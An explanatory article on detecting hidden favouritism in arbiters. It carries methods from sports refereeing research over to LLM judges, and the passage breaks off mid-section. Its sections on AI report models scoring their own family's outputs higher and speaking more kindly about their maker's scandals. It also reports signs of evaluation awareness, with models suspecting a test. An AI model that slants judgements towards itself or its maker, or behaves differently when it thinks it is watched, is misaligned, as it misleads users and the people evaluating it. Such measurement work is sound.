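# Measuring hidden favouritism in AI arbiters with methods from sports refereeing research

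## What is hidden partiality, and why can no single decision reveal it?

Hidden partiality is an arbiter's systematic bias towards one party or group that shows only across many decisions, each of them defensible alone. An arbiter is a person or AI system that decides between parties, or scores their work, and that people expect to be neutral, such as a referee, judge or examiner. Large language models (LLMs) now do some of this work, from marking essays to helping settle disputes. They are AI systems trained on text that can read a case and write a verdict, a score or an explanation. Economists have looked for hidden partiality in sports officials for about two decades, and researchers have begun to apply the same methods to AI.

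The philosopher Bernard Gert's *Impartiality* (2005) defines an agent as impartial, in some respect and towards some group, if the agent's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose from them. So the question "is this arbiter impartial?" is incomplete unless it specifies the respect and the group. A teacher may mark exams without regard to sex and still call on boys more often in class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adds that, on Gert's account, impartiality is "a property of a set of decisions" by one agent towards one group.

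Partiality does not have to be intentional to fit the definition. In *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, Price and Wolfers (2010) found that NBA players were called for more personal fouls by crews of another race than by crews of their own. In BYU News' *Study*, the two economists describe a gap of 4 percent that referees neither think about nor intend. They estimated that it was still large enough to affect the outcome of an appreciable number of games.

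### Error, strictness and partiality

An arbiter can judge badly without favouring anyone. Gert gives the example of a disgruntled baseball umpire. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls a "strike", which helps the pitcher, if the pitch passed through an area called the strike zone, and a "ball" if it didn't. Gert's umpire calls a wide zone for three innings, a narrow one for the next three, then a wide one again. He always stays within accepted readings of the rule and doesn't care which team gains. His inconsistency makes him a bad umpire, but he is impartial between the teams.

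Random error is the more common form of inconsistency. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) distilled 500 questions from American appeal cases that had split the judges two to one. They put each question to three then-current models 20 times in identical wording, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 named different winners across runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but another finding probably still holds. A legal expert read pairs of opposite verdicts from the same model on the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. Questions like these are close calls, meaning that the rules and the evidence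 leave both outcomes defensible.

General strictness or leniency is a steadier fault, and it can be very large without favouring anyone. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLMs marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human reference and the harshest scored 189 below it. Yet all 12 correlated with the human scores about equally well (0.47 to 0.56), because adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change a correlation. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained human markers differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the models differed by 15 to 33%. If the most lenient model marks one school's essays and the harshest marks another's, the first school gains an average advantage of about 219 points per essay, though neither model favours either school.

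Whether a tendency counts as strictness or partiality also depends on the group one asks about. Gert imagines two consistent umpires, one who likes high-scoring games and one who likes low-scoring games. Both are impartial between the teams, but neither is impartial between pitchers and batters.

It helps to write the faults as parts of one sum:

score = merit of the work + arbiter's general leniency + favour towards this party + random error

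Averaging many runs shrinks only the last term, which is why Sunkavalli found that repeated marking made a model's scores steadier but not more accurate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, used a coarser division in which bias is the average of the errors, noise is their variability, and mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. That division can hide partiality completely. If a grader adds 5 points to every essay from one group and subtracts 5 from every essay from another group of the same size, the average error is zero. All of the partiality then appears as noise in the pooled figures, and only a comparison between the groups reveals the 10-point gap.

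### Ten thousand disputes

Suppose an arbiter decides 10,000 disputes, each between a party of kind A and a party of kind B, and the two kinds are equally deserving. In 8,000 of them the answer is clear, the arbiter gets it right, and each kind wins half. The other 2,000 are close calls, and the arbiter rules for A in 55% of them.

| | Disputes | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
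| Close calls | 2,000 | 1,100 | 900 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,100 | 4,900 |

A wins 51% of all disputes. A neutral arbiter would have given each side about 1,000 of the close calls, so A has won 100 disputes that would otherwise have gone to the other side. No ruling looks wrong, because the arbiter favours A only where either answer would have been acceptable.

The tilted arbiter rules for A in a close dispute with probability 0.55 and a neutral one with probability 0.50, so one such ruling raises the odds of a tilt by a factor of only 1.1. Even someone who knew the exact size of the tilt could not pick out the 100 altered disputes. A B party who lost one of them has no argument that the other losing B parties lack. Of the 1,100 close rulings for A, 1,000 would have gone to A anyway, so the chance that any given one was altered is 1 in 11.

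A single decision can be partial, but an outsider can't tell that it is without knowing the arbiter's real reason. Hooker gives an example in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* Ivan has to reward people in proportion to their contribution. He counts strength for more than planning, which is a reasonable reading of the rule, but he does so because he likes strong people better than clever ones. Anyone who knows his motive can call a single allocation partial, but the allocation alone doesn't show it, because a colleague who sincerely thought strength mattered more would have made the same one. Kahneman held nearly the opposite view. He told Nesterak that only statistics can show noise, but that people can recognise bias in a single decision. His example was an employer who turns a woman down because she is a woman, which works because it supplies the employer's reason.

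### Why sport became the laboratory

*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2007) points out that most industries have no usable data on how evaluators judge people. Baseball, however, has a record of every pitch. The study collected 2.1 million pitches from three American seasons, of which umpires had to judge 1.13 million. A single umpire makes each call, so there is no group decision to separate into individual judgments. The league also rotates its umpires in crews, and each member takes the position behind the batter every fourth game, which makes the pairing of umpire and starting pitcher close to random. If strict umpires mostly drew one kind of pitcher, a gap in the calls could come from the schedule rather than from favouritism.

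The rules are also public and fairly precise, and sometimes a machine records what really happened. In *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, Cho and Lee (2026) used 1.2 million tracked pitches from the top Korean league, which handed its ball and strike calls to an automated system in 2024. Because the location of each pitch was recorded, they could compare the calls for star batters and other batters on pitches near the edge of the strike zone. Human umpires had called slightly fewer strikes against the stars. The size of the effect depends on how finely one matches pitches by location, but Cho and Lee estimate it at about one run per star per season, which is too small for a spectator to notice.

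In basketball, human reviewers take the place of the tracking system. The NBA publishes their review of the calls and missed calls in the last two minutes of close games. Pelechrinis (2022), in *Implicit Biases in Refereeing*, counted the errors in eight seasons of these reports and found that the home side had benefited from about 146 more of them than chance would predict. He left out correct decisions not to call a foul, because the reviewers' criteria for listing those had changed from year to year.

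### The statistical ideas

Any count of decisions varies by chance. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed figure and the figure that endless cases of the same kind would give. For a share *p* of *n* independent decisions, it is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). With 2,000 close calls and an even split, it is 1.1 percentage points, so a result of 55% is more than four standard errors from the neutral 50%.

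A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and such intervals contain the true figure in 95 of 100 repetitions. For the close calls above, the interval runs from 52.8% to 57.2%. Pooling all 10,000 disputes and treating each as a separate coin toss gives an interval from 50.02% to 51.98%, which barely excludes 50%. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) calculates an interval for each of 39 referees in the American women's basketball league. Six called significantly more fouls on players whose skin tone differed from their own, and seven called significantly fewer. Luck alone would produce a significant difference for about two of the 39. An average over all 39 could have been near zero, hiding both groups.

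The analyst can check the same thing with a permutation test, which makes fewer assumptions. The analyst swaps the labels A and B at random in each dispute, recomputes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times to see what gaps arise by chance. In the example, fewer than one shuffle in 100,000 would give either side at least 1,100 of the 2,000 close calls. Sunkavalli used a test of this kind to check whether an update had changed a model's severity, in effect by randomly swapping the old and new versions' scores for each essay. In a related test, Pelechrinis simulated the league's errors at their usual rate for each type of violation, and the home side did as well as it had in reality in fewer than 1 in 100 simulations.

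These tests can show that a gap is more than luck but not what causes it, so analysts try to remove influences other than favouritism. A fixed effect does this by giving each arbiter, party or case a separate baseline in a statistical model, which takes stable differences between them out of the comparison. Once every umpire and pitcher has a baseline, an umpire's strictness or a pitcher's accuracy can no longer be mistaken for favouritism. In Parsons and colleagues' raw data, umpires called strikes on 32.1% of judged pitches when they shared the pitcher's race or ethnicity and 31.5% when they did not. With the baselines and other controls, the gap fell to 0.27 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 12 times in 100 if a match had no influence. The implied confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about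 0.6. Parsons and colleagues called this evidence weak and based their case on how the gap varied with how closely umpires were scrutinised.

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes one condition for some decisions but not others, as an experimenter would. The Korean league's switch to machine calls is an example. Before the switch, umpires were 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike on a border pitch when the count of balls and strikes favoured the batter. Cho and Lee detected no such adjustment afterwards.

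Other things may change at the same time, and the usual correction is difference-in-differences. Suppose a company replaces its arbiter in one country, and A's share of close calls there falls from 55% to 51%. In a second country, which kept the old arbiter, the share falls from 55% to 54% over the same months. The estimated effect of the replacement is the 4-point fall minus the 1-point fall, or 3 points. This assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) applied this form of comparison to AI. They compared the gap between older and younger job applicants in ten models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The gap moved against older applicants by 3.6 points.

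### What changes when the arbiter is an AI system

A referee can't judge the same foul twice without remembering the first decision, but an LLM with no memory of earlier runs can receive the same case a thousand times, with or without the parties' names exchanged. An auditor can therefore get many decisions from one case. A single reversal after a name swap proves little, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme got reversals without changing a word. The auditor needs to compare the rate of reversals with the swap to the rate without it. Even a thousand runs of one dispute measure only the favouritism in that dispute, which may not match the favouritism in others.

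The second difference is scale. If one model decides a million disputes with the same mix and the same tilt as in the example, the tilt changes the outcome of 10,000 of them, all in the same direction. A thousand human arbiters would each have their own tilt, and some of these would cancel out. Bone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that discrimination by human employers varied widely from firm to firm, and worry that shared models will replace this variation with one pattern. In their simulated hiring, the share of applicants shut out across the models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. Much of the agreement probably reflected skills and degrees, as an employer would want, but the share shut out ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups.

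Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the danger is overstated. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, and that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes trace back to a single ranking. Both points seem right for disputes, where every case has one loser whoever decides it. But the first point doesn't address who loses, and when arbiters all favour the same side, the extra losses fall on the other side everywhere. The second is a reason for optimism only if someone checks the rankings for discrimination.

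An AI arbiter can also change suddenly when its model is updated. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000, so an audit of one version may not hold for the next. Researchers can measure such a change by having both versions mark the same essays, whereas sports economists can't compare last season's umpire with the same umpire today in this way. The comparison requires the old version to stay available, and one of Sunkavalli's 12 models, Sonnet 4, became inaccessible after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones.

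## How can favouritism be told apart from real differences in merit?

A skating judge who gives a compatriot the highest mark of the day may be favouring that skater, or the skater may have been the best. An analyst can't tell which from the judge's own marks, however many there are, because strong skaters earn high marks from everyone. Economists therefore compare the judge's marks with those other judges gave the same performances.

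As before, a score is the sum of the party's merit, or strength, the arbiter's general leniency, favour towards that party and random error. The favour term is a match effect, because it belongs to one pairing of arbiter and party and not to either of them alone. Suppose that a judge from North and a judge from South each mark one skater from each country. North's skater deserves 80 points and South's deserves 70. North's judge is lenient and adds 3 points to every mark, and both judges add 2 points for a compatriot. Leaving random error aside, the marks are:

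| | North's skater | South's skater |
|---|---|---|
| North's judge | 85 | 73 |
| South's judge | 80 | 72 |

Both judges favour their compatriot by 2 points, but the 10-point difference in merit hides this when scores are compared along the rows. North's judge puts the compatriot 12 points ahead of the foreigner, while South's judge puts the compatriot 8 points behind. An analyst who read those gaps as favouritism would wrongly conclude that North's judge is badly biased towards its own country and that South's judge is biased against its own.

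Comparing the two judges' marks for the same skater removes the effect of merit, because both judges watched the same performance. North's judge gave North's skater 5 points more than South's judge did, and South's judge gave South's skater 1 point less than North's judge did. North's judge is also 3 points more lenient, which raises the first difference by 3 and lowers the second by 3. Adding the differences cancels the leniency and leaves 5 − 1 = 4 points, the sum of the 2-point favours each judge gave their own skater.

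In general, judge j gives skater c the score a_j + b_c + m_jc, where a is leniency, b is strength and m is the match effect. Subtracting the gap in South's row (80 − 72) from the gap in North's (85 − 73) cancels leniency and strength, leaving m_NN − m_NS − m_SN + m_SS. For hundreds of judges and skaters, a regression with a fixed effect for each judge and each performance does the same subtraction across the whole data set. This method works only if several arbiters have judged the same party and each arbiter has judged several parties.

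### Judges and their compatriots

In ski jumping and figure skating, judges from several countries mark every performance, so the ordinary records already contain different judges' marks for the same performance. The economist Eric Zitzewitz used these records in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006) and found that judges in both sports marked compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did. His later study, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2012), puts the skating bias at 0.45 within-performance standard deviations, a unit based on the typical spread of the judges' marks for one performance. If the marks follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.45 moves a judge from the middle of the panel to about the most generous third. A bias of this size is large enough to detect in 20 to 25 performances.

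Later studies mostly found the same, though many were weak. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of favouritism towards compatriots and found that half had not controlled for leniency, so a judge who scored everyone generously could appear to favour compatriots. Twelve studies used regressions that could separate leniency from favouritism. All of them found favouritism in at least one sport, although those on gymnastics found none in the acrobatic and trampoline events. Where the studies can be compared, the bias ranges from 13% to 50% of a within-performance standard deviation.

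Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, assembled the marks that 620 judges gave to 23,254 figure skating performances between 2016 and 2026, which makes 206,983 pairs of a judge and a performance. For each pair they calculated the total that the skater would have received if the whole panel had marked as that judge did. They expressed it as a percentage of roughly the best score of the season in that event. Their regression is

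judge's total = performance's baseline + judge's baseline + compatriot premium + error

where the premium applies only if judge and skater come from the same national federation. It came to 1.73% of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 1.8. Skating panels drop the highest and lowest marks before averaging, but Liu and Shen calculate that this removes only a small part of a typical premium, probably because a slightly inflated mark is seldom the highest on the panel.

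A premium from one judge in nine can still matter in a close contest. Liu and Shen simulated the 2026 Winter Olympics with other panels that the random draw could have produced. The ice dance title went to a different couple in 45 to 57% of the draws, and the women's title went to a different skater in 20 to 27%. Favouritism can't account for all of these changes, because judges also have honest disagreements.

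Individual judges can differ greatly from averages like these. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) contrasts South Korea with the Netherlands, but part of the difference comes from one Korean judge with a very large bias towards compatriots and two Dutch judges who marked their compatriots unusually low. Estimates for single judges are also much less certain than the average. Liu and Shen do not identify biased individuals, because the usual tests would tend to single out judges who sit on more panels and come from larger federations.

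The premium doesn't show that judges mean to cheat, either. Judges may prefer the style they often share with skaters from their own country. Cautious judges may also mark down skaters whose ability they are unsure of, and judges usually know their compatriots better from domestic competitions. Liu and Shen tested these explanations with events in which a lottery sets the starting order. Taste and familiarity don't depend on the lottery, but the premium was smaller for compatriots who skated later. They conclude that at least a fifth of the average premium has some other cause. They think that cause is strategy, because a judge who marks an early skater can't yet tell how many extra points would change the placings.

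### Fouls in the NBA

Three referees work each basketball game. They don't give separate marks that could be compared, and the published box score lists their names but not who called which foul. Price and Wolfers therefore compared crews, testing whether the gap in fouls between black and white players changed with the share of white referees.

Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, give the raw averages for the 2003 to 2006 seasons, which came after the original data but before newspapers reported the finding in 2007. These are fouls per 48 minutes, the length of a game:

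| White referees in the crew | White players | Black players | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.13 | 4.40 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 4.92 | 4.35 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 4.78 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 4.23 | 0.44 |

White players drew more fouls than black players from every kind of crew, which Pope and colleagues put down to the different roles that black and white players tend to have on court. Someone who looked only at the all-white crews would therefore wrongly conclude that they were harder on white players. The sign of partiality is the change in the gap, which shrinks by 0.29 fouls between the top row and the bottom one.

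The original study used 259,014 records from the 1991 to 2002 seasons, each covering one player in one game. Its regression gave every player and every referee a separate baseline and controlled for playing at home and starting the game. Players were called for 0.182 more fouls per 48 minutes when the whole crew was of the other racial group than when it was of their own. This is about 4% of the average of 4.46 fouls, and the two economists described the gap as unintended. The standard error of 0.062 fouls implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.30, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or well above it. The same regression on the 2003 to 2006 seasons gave 0.230, so the first result was probably not a fluke.

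Baselines can't correct for the bias that arises if white crews are assigned to games in which white players happen to behave well. Price and Wolfers could largely discount this possibility because crews were assigned to games almost at random with respect to race. An auditor of AI systems can do better by sending every case to every arbiter.

### Language models that judge their relatives

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares work, often the outputs of other models. Researchers have found that these judges can show self-preference, scoring their own outputs higher than they merit. Family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of other models from the same developer or model line.

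*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) measured family preference among four families of models with downloadable weights: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. All four are now old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the exact figures. One model from each family answered 194 prompts, and a different model from each family judged the answers two at a time. Each of the four judges saw all six pairings of families in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

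For each pair, the judge had one unit of support to give. An answer got 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both and 0.5 if the judge named a different winner each time. Let P(j,c) be the average support that judge family j gave candidate family c. Because every comparison distributes exactly one unit, each judge's average is always 0.5. A judge can't be lenient to everyone in this design, and the leniency term drops out:

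P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + m_jc

Here b_c is the strength of the candidate family and m_jc is the match effect. The strengths sum to zero, and so do the match effects in every row and column.

The obvious way to measure the bias of family *f* is to take the support that its judge gives its own candidate and subtract the average support that the judge gives the other three. Since the four strengths sum to zero, the other three average −b_f/3, and the same holds for the match effects in the row. The result is

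row-wise score = 4/3 × (b_f + m_ff)

which mixes strength with favour. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the candidate fixed and compared judges. They took the support that a family's candidate got from its own judge and subtracted the average that it got from the other three judges. The same strength appears in both and cancels:

column-wise score = 4/3 × m_ff

The choice between the two makes a large difference:

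| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from the other three judges | Row-wise score | Column-wise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | about +0.06 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | about +0.06 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The Qwen judge gave its relative 0.620 and the other three candidates an average of 0.460, for a row-wise score of 0.160. The Yi judge gave its relative 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501. Each judge lifted its own family by the same 7.6 percentage points, but the row-wise score makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, the row-wise score correlated at 0.95 with a standard measure of candidate strength.

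The global lift, averaged over the four families, was 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Averaging the row-wise scores gives the same figure because the strengths sum to zero. The row-wise method therefore measures the overall amount of favouritism correctly, but it attributes that favouritism to the wrong judges.

Awuni and colleagues then checked whether differences in quality could explain the lift. When they added measured strength, answer length, similarity of style and baselines for each family to a regression, the same-family coefficient rose slightly, from 0.270 to 0.301. A same-family judge therefore raised the candidate's odds by about a third. They also had human researchers compare 400 pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. Two annotators agreed on 266, and on the subset that could be matched to all four judges, adding the human verdicts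 moved the coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382.

These checks are less informative than they look. All four judges read the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain why one judge rated an answer more favourably than another did, and controlling for quality could hardly have changed the coefficient much. The checks leave open whether a Qwen judge detects real merits in Qwen's answers that the other judges miss. Testing this would require an independent standard for each judge's accuracy.

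A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave a lift of 6.6 points, and 72 other ways of analysing the main data all gave a positive lift, from 3.9 to 23.1 points. However, the size of the lift depends a good deal on which judges are on the panel. Removing the Qwen judge reduces it to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge leaves it between 7.1 and 9.1.

The order of the answers also affects the estimate. Overall, the judges named different winners in the two orders for 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma's judge did so for 78.8%. Scoring these pairs as ties avoids counting a preference for the first answer as favouritism, but it also discards any favouritism in them. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. This is probably no better an estimate, because those pairs are a selected group, and many more of them came from Qwen's judge than from Gemma's.

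Part of the favour may come from familiarity, as it might in skating. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, or fragment of text, and these probabilities can be used to measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in answers from models in their own family as to tokens in answers from other models. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

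This result does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can shift the coefficients even without a causal link, and shared training data could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. The measure also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. An experiment that changed how predictable an answer was without changing its quality would be better evidence. Even if familiarity is the reason, a developer whose model loses to one related to the judge is no better off.

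### Models discussing their makers

A language model can also be partial towards the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models discuss a scandal more kindly when it involves their own maker. Here the model is the arbiter and the company in the scandal is the party being judged.

Finke and Casper searched two years of New York Times articles and popular links on the technology forum Hacker News for coverage of AI companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how controversial or damaging each story was and grouped reports of the same event. Finke and Casper kept the highest-rated stories, added 17 that experts suggested, and found 15 more by hand for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had too few. After dropping stories whose full text they could not obtain, they had 206 negative stories about seven companies. They chose three models from each company, 21 in total,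 usually the oldest and newest available in April 2026 and one other.

Finke and Casper used 25 question templates to ask each model about the stories. Some questions were requests for a summary or for an opinion on whether the author was fair. Others were about whether to cancel a subscription, whether an employee should leave, or whether the company needed new leadership. Other models then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, and the average measured how favourable the answer was to the company. Half of each model's answers were about its own maker and half were about other companies. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and method before collecting the answers.

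Comparing the two halves directly would repeat the row-wise mistake, since one company's scandals may be worse than another's. Their regression was

favourability = model's baseline + story's baseline + grader's baseline + template's baseline + partiality × own-company indicator + error

The model's baseline accounts for how cheerful the model is in general, and the story's baseline accounts for how bad the news is. The indicator is +½ when the story concerns the model's maker and −½ otherwise, so partiality equals the full difference between the two cases. It would equal 1 for a model entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else, and −1 for the reverse.

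For their permutation test, Finke and Casper fitted the regression without the partiality term and took the residuals, the part of each score the regression didn't explain. They shuffled the residuals among answers with the same model company, grader company and template, added them back to the fitted scores, and estimated partiality again. They repeated this a million times. Because testing seven companies gives seven chances of a false alarm, they also applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each company.

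| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

For the top four companies, chance would produce an estimate this large less than once in 100,000 tries, even after the correction. xAI's figure corresponds to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale and OpenAI's to about 0.14, which no user could notice in a single conversation. The extreme answers are easier to spot. The question in one template was how a user should change their dealings with xAI after reading that its model Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 recommended no change and counted xAI's response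 in the company's favour.

Finke and Casper checked whether the result arose because some stories broke after a model's training data ended, but the estimates barely changed. Scores varied more between models from the same company, with DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.133 and the newer V4 Pro at 0.048. At all four companies with a detectable bias, the newest and most capable models were the least biased. This could be due to real progress, coincidence or evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. Two of the Claude models sometimes wrote that the user might be testing them. They mostly suspected a trap using fake news, which might have made them more protective of Anthropic. In a keyword search, Anthropic's models showed signs of doubting the story in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies.

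The experiment doesn't show where the loyalty comes from. A company might train it in deliberately, or it might be an accidental result of training on text by employees who think well of their employer, or of instructions written for another purpose. Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, for example, ask it to be even-handed on political topics and also to be cautious about its own actions that would harm Anthropic's reputation. Finke and Casper also suggest that a model might on its own develop the goal of protecting its maker, though they have no direct evidence for this.

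Finke and Casper also tested the graders, which were models from the same seven companies, for loyalty and found none. The estimates ranged from −0.005 for Anthropic to 0.016 for Alibaba, and every confidence interval included zero. Finke and Casper find this unsurprising because the graders could only guess which model had written each answer. But the test measured loyalty to the company each story was about, which the graders did know. For example, it compared how a grader from xAI and other graders scored answers about xAI's scandals. The graders may have shown no loyalty because they followed a detailed scoring guide, while a model answering a user has to choose what to emphasise and recommend.

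This is compatible with the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found. They compared the judge's family with the family of the model that wrote the answer, whereas the test of graders compared the grader's company with the company in the news. A judge can favour answers from its own model family without being influenced by their maker's reputation. If it prefers text that it finds predictable, it can do this even when the answers aren't labelled with their source. Llama, Qwen and Gemma all come from companies whose models showed no detectable loyalty in Finke and Casper's main test, although the versions differ.

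Family preference is also unlikely to have produced the main result. A grader that favours all writing by models from its own family raises their scores both for stories about their maker and for other stories. Finke and Casper balanced the graders across both kinds of story, so most of this effect cancels out.

### Penalties and shared biases

A match effect is always relative. The 4 points in the example with North and South could also arise if each judge took 2 points off the foreigner and added none for the compatriot, or if North's judge added 4 points for a compatriot and South's judge were neutral.

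Price and Wolfers say their results can't show whether the bias comes from white or black referees. From 2003 to 2006, all-white crews called 0.46 fewer fouls against white players than crews with no white referees did, and 0.17 fewer against black players. The data fit two explanations. If white referees are more lenient with everyone by 0.17 fouls, all of the partiality lies in how the crews treated white players. If they are more lenient by 0.46, black players missed out on leniency they should have received. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, this distinction hardly exists, because any support a judge gives its relative has to come from another candidate.

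Skating partly solves this problem because most skaters at an event are neither a judge's compatriots nor close rivals of those compatriots, so the judge's marks for them can serve as a neutral baseline. Liu and Shen defined a rival as a foreign skater who starts within three places of the judge's compatriot. They did not use final placings because a penalty would itself change who finished next to whom. In the second part of the competition, where the leaders skate last, judges lowered rivals' marks by 0.20% of the scale and raised compatriots' marks by 1.70%. Three or four judges may each have a reason to mark down the same skater, and Liu and Shen estimate that these penalties together can reach 36 to 48% of one compatriot's premium. Judges penalised a rival who skated after their compatriot only while the compatriot was still in contention.

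Earlier evidence for such penalties was limited. Braeunig counted six studies, only one of which both controlled for leniency and found a penalty. That penalty was 5 to 7% of a within-performance standard deviation, in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics. Much of the difference may come from how the studies identified rivals.

A bias that every arbiter shares is harder to deal with, because comparing arbiters makes it look like merit. If a compatriot judge adds 3 points to a skater's mark and every other judge adds 1, the comparison shows a premium of 2 points, and the remaining point looks like good skating. Zitzewitz found that skaters with a compatriot on the panel also received higher marks from the other judges than they did at events without one, and he suspected that judges were trading votes. If so, comparing judges on the same performance understates the skater's advantage,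 because it subtracts the other judges' inflation from the compatriot's when the two should be added.

It is unclear how often judges change their marks in response to a colleague's favouritism. In ski jumping, Zitzewitz's 2006 study found that other judges partly offset it. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, found no significant change in the other judges' marks over the seven seasons to 2017. Liu and Shen found much weaker evidence of favours between skating judges once they controlled for signs of quality, such as a skater's past championship results and choreographer. An improving skater may help their federation earn a place on the judging panel, so the skater's marks can rise just as a compatriot joins it.

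A shared bias is a serious possibility for AI systems. Awuni and colleagues cite evidence that errors by different LLM judges are correlated, so a panel can provide fewer independent judgements than it has members. If all four of their judges overrated confident answers and Qwen wrote the most confident ones, the calculation would count the resulting advantage as Qwen's strength. Finke and Casper's story baselines would likewise include any leniency towards one company that all 21 models shared. If every model were lenient towards AI companies in general, their design would detect no partiality. Detecting that leniency would require a measure, independent of the models, of how favourable the answers should be.

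## What can stand in for the correct decision?

A record of the correct decisions can reveal even a bias that every arbiter shares, as long as the record doesn't come from the arbiters. Researchers call such a record ground truth. One example is the tracked position of a baseball. With ground truth, an analyst can check whom the wrong decisions helped, without having to estimate how much each party deserved.

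### Counting errors by party

Suppose an arbiter rules on 1,000 claims from parties of kind A and 1,000 from parties of kind B, and an auditor later learns which claims were valid.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 600 | 400 |
| Valid claims rejected | 30 | 40 |
| Invalid claims | 400 | 600 |
| Invalid claims approved | 40 | 30 |
| All approvals | 610 | 390 |
| False negative rate | 5% | 10% |
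| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |

The false negative rate is the share of valid claims that the arbiter rejected, and the false positive rate is the share of invalid claims that it approved. A's approval rate is 22 points higher than B's, but 20 of those points reflect merit, because A made 200 more valid claims. Both error rates show partiality towards A. The arbiter rejected A's valid claims half as often as B's and approved A's invalid claims twice as often. Overall, A got 10 more approvals than it deserved and B got 10 fewer. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed this, because the arbiter decided 93% of each side's claims correctly.

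Raw counts of errors can mislead too. An arbiter who got 10% of each side's claims wrong, valid and invalid alike, would reject 60 of A's valid claims and approve 40 of its invalid ones. On balance, A would lose 20 approvals and B would gain 20, even though the arbiter is careless rather than partial. Error rates avoid this problem, but comparing them is fair only if the two sides' cases are equally hard. If A's invalid claims are nearly valid, an impartial arbiter will approve more of them by mistake. Analysts therefore need to compare cases of similar difficulty, as Cho and Lee did when they matched Korean baseball pitches by location.

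### Pitches and late fouls

Greenemeier's *Umpires Show Bias for Stars and Strikes* describes a study by Jerry Kim and Brayden King of more than 700,000 pitches from the 2008 and 2009 American baseball seasons. Umpires miscalled about 14% of the pitches at which the batter didn't swing. They tended to favour pitchers who had been picked for the league's annual All-Star game, especially those with a reputation for good control. When a pitch is hard to see, an umpire who expects an accurate pitcher to hit the strike zone may be guessing sensibly. But the rule concerns where the ball went, and the guess still gives a famous pitcher strikes that an unknown one would not get.

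From the NBA's reviews of late-game calls, Pelechrinis calculated the home team's net gain as

(wrong calls against visitors + missed violations by the home team) − (wrong calls against the home team + missed violations by visitors)

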